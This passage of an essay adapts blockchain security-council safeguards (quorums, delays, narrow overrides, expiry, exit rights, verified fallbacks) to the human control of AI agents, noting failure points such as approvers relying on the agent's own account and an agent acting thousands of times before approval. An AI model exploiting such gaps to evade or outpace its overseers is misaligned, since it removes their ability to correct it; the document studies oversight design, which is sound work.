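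*The bounded authority problem* (jemhs) treats the limits on a council as separate design choices, such as a list of powers, a standard of evidence, a delay and an end date. An AI company could combine several of these limits.

| Limit on the override | Existing example | What an AI system would need |
|---|---|---|
| Quorum | Nine of 12 Arbitrum members | Approvers who fail independently and can respond quickly |
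| Delay | A pause on withdrawals | Actions whose effects the system can hold back |
| Narrow scope | A bypass for one sensor | Overrides that waive one rule and leave the rest in force |
| Automatic expiry | A pump's start-up timer | A safe state to return to when the time runs out |
| Exit rights | 7 or 30 days to leave a rollup | Affected people who know about the change and can leave |
| Proved fallback | The backup controller in Simplex | A safe state, and a model accurate enough to reach it |

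Ten copies of one model would make a poor approval council, because they share the same faults. People can also fail together if they all rely on the same agent's account of the emergency. An AI company would need some approvers from outside the company and evidence that the agent did not write. Approval can also be too slow. *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) reports that Arbitrum's council completed an upgrade in October 2025 about two hours after hearing of a flaw. The fix in May 2026 took 66 hours, including 40 minutes of signing at the end. An agent taking five actions a second would take 12,000 in those 40 minutes, so someone has to be able to stop it before the council meets.

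A payment company could make deletions reversible by hiding records for a week before erasing them. A mistaken override would then do much less damage. Delay doesn't help once a message has gone out or when a repair is urgent.

Stage 2's rule has some appeal for AI because a contradiction between proofs is objective evidence of a fault. A company could run two checkers, written by different teams, and let people intervene only when the two disagree. This would catch a bug in one checker, but both would accept the same bad action if they shared a mistaken specification or world model. Rollups largely avoid that problem because they have exact rules, under which a payment is valid if the right key signed it and the account has enough money. But those rules did not distinguish a thief from an owner, and Arbitrum's council intervened when it thought the difference mattered. An AI system's specification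 would leave out far more, so its operators would want to overrule it for reasons that no checker can detect.

**Automatic expiry.** The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives blockchain addresses readable names, has a council that can cancel decisions but not start them. According to ENS's *security council* documentation, anyone can remove this power after two years, without the council's agreement. Permission for an AI agent to act should expire in the same way. A block on a dangerous action shouldn't expire automatically, because it may end before anyone has fixed the danger. Attackers could have got in if Arbitrum's block on new Stylus programs had ended automatically after a week.

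**Exit rights** transfer least well. A rollup user who dislikes an upgrade can withdraw money before it takes effect, and a payment company's customers might do the same if they had notice that it was weakening its gate. Hospital patients and people who live near a chemical plant usually can't leave in time, and many people whom an AI system could harm will never have been its customers. Even rollup users aren't always protected, because at Stage 1 the waiting period applies only to upgrades from outside the council, so a council acting in an emergency can move users' money before they know about it.

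**A proved fallback** is probably the most useful of the six for an AI that runs a machine or a database, since engineers can often describe a safe state and a way to reach it. It is much less useful for an agent that negotiates contracts or gives medical advice. Stopping such an agent prevents new mistakes, but no verified controller can take over a half-finished negotiation, and people may already be acting on the advice.
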